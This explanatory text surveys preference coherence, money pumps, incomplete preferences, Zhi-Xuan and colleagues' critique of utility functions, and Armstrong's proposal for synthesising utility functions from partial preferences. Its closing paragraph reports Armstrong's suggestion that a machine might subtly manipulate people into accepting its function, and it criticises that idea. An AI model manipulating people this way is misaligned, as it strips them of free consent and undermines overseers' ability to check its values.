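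They accept that some mistakes are clear. If two suppliers sell the same electricity, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has made an error, because we can rank the tariffs by price without knowing anything about the customer's mind. We have no similar way to rank a mug against money or an apple against a chocolate bar. The office workers who chose their snacks when hungry noticed different things about the food from those who had just eaten, but this doesn't mean they reasoned badly. Even if people made no errors of reasoning, their judgements might still conflict.

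*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without an inner agent by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On the structural account, a purified preference is what we get by making someone's attitudes coherent, and we don't have to claim that they had it all along. Hausman also replied to the criticism. In their response, *On the Econ within*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the behavioural economics they were attacking. He supports purification for measuring welfare but has serious reservations about using nudges as policy.

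The structural account avoids the strange psychology, but we can't use it to decide whether the mug is worth $7.12 or $3.12. Either value is coherent if we drop the other. The dispute over patients' and the public's values has the same problem, because neither group's answers are simply a corrected version of the other's. It seems more modest, and easier to test, to treat a correction as a prediction of what the client would say after thinking about the conflict. An analyst can check that prediction by asking a sample of clients. If most of them reject the corrected answers, the analyst has no grounds for using the formula to represent their values.

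### Money pumps

The best-known argument for being coherent is the money pump, which came up earlier in defence of transitivity. If the tenant who prefers flat X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X starts with Z and pays £10 for each swap to a flat she prefers, she moves to Y, then to X, then back to Z, and has £30 less.

One reply is that most tenants would notice and refuse by the third or fourth trade. Competitors may also offer better terms than a trader who tries this, so circular preferences can survive in a market without costing much. And some people may want to go in a circle. *Consistencies as meta preferences* mentions a person who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes to spend weekends in San Jose. They keep paying to travel between the three, but nobody is exploiting them. Their preference depends on the day, so "being in Berkeley" is too coarse a description of the outcome.

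These replies weaken the argument without refuting it. If the tenant's preferences still form a circle after we describe the flats fully, she has a reason to worry about it, at least when someone offers her the trades. But the argument gives her no reason to give up one of the three preferences rather than another, so it can't justify the ranking that a least-squares fit produces.

Money pumps are less convincing as an argument for completeness. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who can't decide between staying in a democracy, at serious risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. If the offer to move came with £500, she would prefer it to the offer without the money, but she still couldn't rank either against staying. She might therefore give up the offer with the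 £500 to stay, and later give up staying for the offer without it. She would then have lost £500 without ever accepting something she considered worse than what she had.

She can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. She rejected the move with £500, so she would refuse the move without it. Elliott Thornley made this reply in 2023, and Petersen worked out a rule for choosing that protects people with incomplete preferences from every such pump. But her choice then depends on past offers as well as on what she can still get. Johan Gustafsson, who has given the fullest defence of money-pump arguments, thinks rational choices shouldn't depend on the past in this way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues side with Thornley and note that many decision theorists don't regard completeness as a requirement of rationality.

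### Using a set of utility functions

If someone can't rank two options, we can represent their preferences by a set of utility functions instead of one. They find A at least as good as B if and only if

**EU(A) ≥ EU(B) for every utility function in the set**

If some utility functions in the set give A a higher expected utility and others give B a higher one, the pair is unranked. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of utility functions can represent preferences over lotteries in this way if the preferences satisfy the expected utility axioms other than completeness, with a slightly stronger form of continuity.

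The traveller from the first section was sure they wouldn't give up Bangkok for a 50% chance of Cardiff, but was undecided about chances between 70% and 80%. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, the set therefore contains every function that gives Bangkok a utility between 0.7 and 0.8.

| Choice | Expected utilities | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bangkok, or a 50% chance of Cardiff | 0.7 to 0.8, and 0.5 | Bangkok |
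| Bangkok, or a 75% chance of Cardiff | 0.7 to 0.8, and 0.75 | Undecided |
| Bangkok, or a 90% chance of Bangkok | 0.7 to 0.8, and 0.63 to 0.72 | Bangkok |

(In each lottery, the traveller goes to Amsterdam otherwise.) The last row shows why the analyst should keep the whole set and not just a range for each option. The two ranges overlap, but every function in the set ranks a sure trip to Bangkok above a 90% chance of that trip.

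The same mathematics can describe an analyst who hasn't asked enough questions. More questions will shrink the set in that case, but not if the traveller really has no preference. Pressing for an answer will then only create one. A small bonus can help tell a missing preference from indifference. Someone who finds Bangkok and a 75% chance of Cardiff equally good should pick Bangkok if it comes with £20 of spending money, so someone who still can't decide has a gap in their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite two recent experiments, by Cettolin and Riedl in 2019 and by Nielsen and Rigotti in 2023, as evidence that people do have such gaps.

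An analyst has to accept "I can't say" as an answer to find the gaps in someone's preferences. Some people will use it to avoid thinking, so it makes sense to ask again later and keep only the gaps that remain. When the set of utility functions doesn't settle a decision, the adviser can explain what the choice depends on and let the client pick, whereas a utility function with one number for each outcome would have hidden that the choice was still open.

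### Can utilities summarise what people value?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a deeper objection, which is that a utility function records how much better one option is than another, but not why. People usually prefer things for reasons, such as honesty, beauty or health. Without the reasons, an adviser can't tell how a preference should extend to an option the person has never considered. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with people's values, but much of their argument applies to any adviser.

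Listing the attributes of an outcome, as a decision analyst does when valuing jobs, helps, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it isn't enough because many values aren't simple features of an outcome. Whether a research paper is novel depends on what other researchers have already published, and whether an action is helpful depends on what the other person was trying to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options separately by each value, weighs the values against each other where they can, and then acts on the resulting preferences, which may be incomplete. They also point out that even when people do make a trade-off, a single utility doesn't preserve the justification for it.

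They also argue that having a utility function is both too demanding and not informative enough. For many functions, nobody could calculate the best choice in a reasonable time. Yet almost any behaviour, even doing nothing, fits some utility function.

Utilities can still be useful for a particular decision. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people are often willing to trade off their values within a limited context, and that a function can represent their preferences there. Maya, for example, can say how much salary a week of holiday is worth to her this year. The objection is much stronger against using her function for decisions unlike the ones she was asked about. An analyst should record her reasons so that someone can tell when the function no longer applies.

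### Armstrong's proposal to combine partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences. In 2019, Armstrong proposed building a utility function from people's mental models. He had AI systems in mind, but every analyst faces the same problem of turning contradictory judgements into numbers.

Armstrong starts from the *partial preference*, a comparison between two situations that differ in one respect, made within the person's simplified picture of the world at the time. For example, "I don't want to go down that alley, lest I get mugged" belongs to a model of the alley that includes muggers and leaves out almost everything else. Treating such thoughts as preferences is a normative assumption, as Armstrong says, but it avoids the earlier impossibility result because it relies on what happens inside the person's head as well as on behaviour.

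The proposal has roughly these steps:

1. Collect partial preferences, including those the person would express if asked a short hypothetical question. Long questions could create preferences or manipulate the person.
2. Give each one a weight according to how strongly the person holds it, with less weight for extreme or unfamiliar situations.
3. Group similar preferences and extend them to situations the person hasn't considered.
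4. Put them on a common scale and add them up.
5. Adjust the weights using meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer.

Suppose Maya can walk home through the alley or along the main road. Her wish to get home sooner favours the alley with a weight of 2, and her fear of being mugged favours the road with a weight of 3, so the road wins. But she also wishes she were less fearful. If this meta-preference halves the weight of her fear to 1.5, the alley wins.

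The function describes the person at one time and isn't meant to make them better, so a selfish person gets a selfish utility function. It does exclude preferences that rest on false beliefs. If someone wants to date a person only because they wrongly think it would make them happy, the method keeps the wish to be happy and discards the wish to date that person.

Wei Dai doubted that anyone could carry out the third step. He values the existence of positive conscious experiences, but he doesn't know how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one. Extending that preference to every possible situation would therefore require solving a hard philosophical problem, and he didn't see how standard machine learning could do it. He thought a more promising approach was to understand how people do philosophy and teach that to a machine. Armstrong agreed that machine learning wasn't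 yet up to the task, but he placed the difficulty earlier, in working out what the person's concepts refer to. That doesn't make the problem any easier. When Dai asked how we could be confident that the result would capture what we care about, Armstrong pointed to the rest of his proposal and said that more research was needed.

Charlie Steiner, another AI safety researcher, objected that the function would exist in the machine's model of the person, not in the person, so there would be no "actual preferences" to check it against. Armstrong accepted this and said it was one reason he wrote of synthesising the function rather than learning it. People's preferences aren't consistent, so the aim is an adequate approximation that covers the contradictions.

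*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Steiner's longer criticism, argues that the proposal specifies too many parts before anyone knows how to build them. Just identifying the mental model behind a stated preference may require a machine that already understands people very well. Steiner is also wary of meta-preferences, because people say things about how to weigh their own preferences that would be disastrous if a machine acted on them. Maya, for example, has just gone down the alley because she wished to be braver. One reader suggested that a machine could find cases where plausible ways of extending someone's preferences disagree, then ask the person about those cases. Steiner replied that people give contradictory answers about unfamiliar situations, often without enough thought, so asking might not resolve the disagreement.

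Armstrong also notes that people dislike having values imposed on them, so if a machine announced what someone really preferred, they would almost certainly say "no". He suggests involving them in building the function, much as an analyst returns conflicting judgements to a client. He also suggests that if the function were safe enough, we might want the machine to manipulate people subtly into accepting it. That would defeat the purpose of asking them, because a person's agreement is evidence that the function is right only if they were free to reject it.
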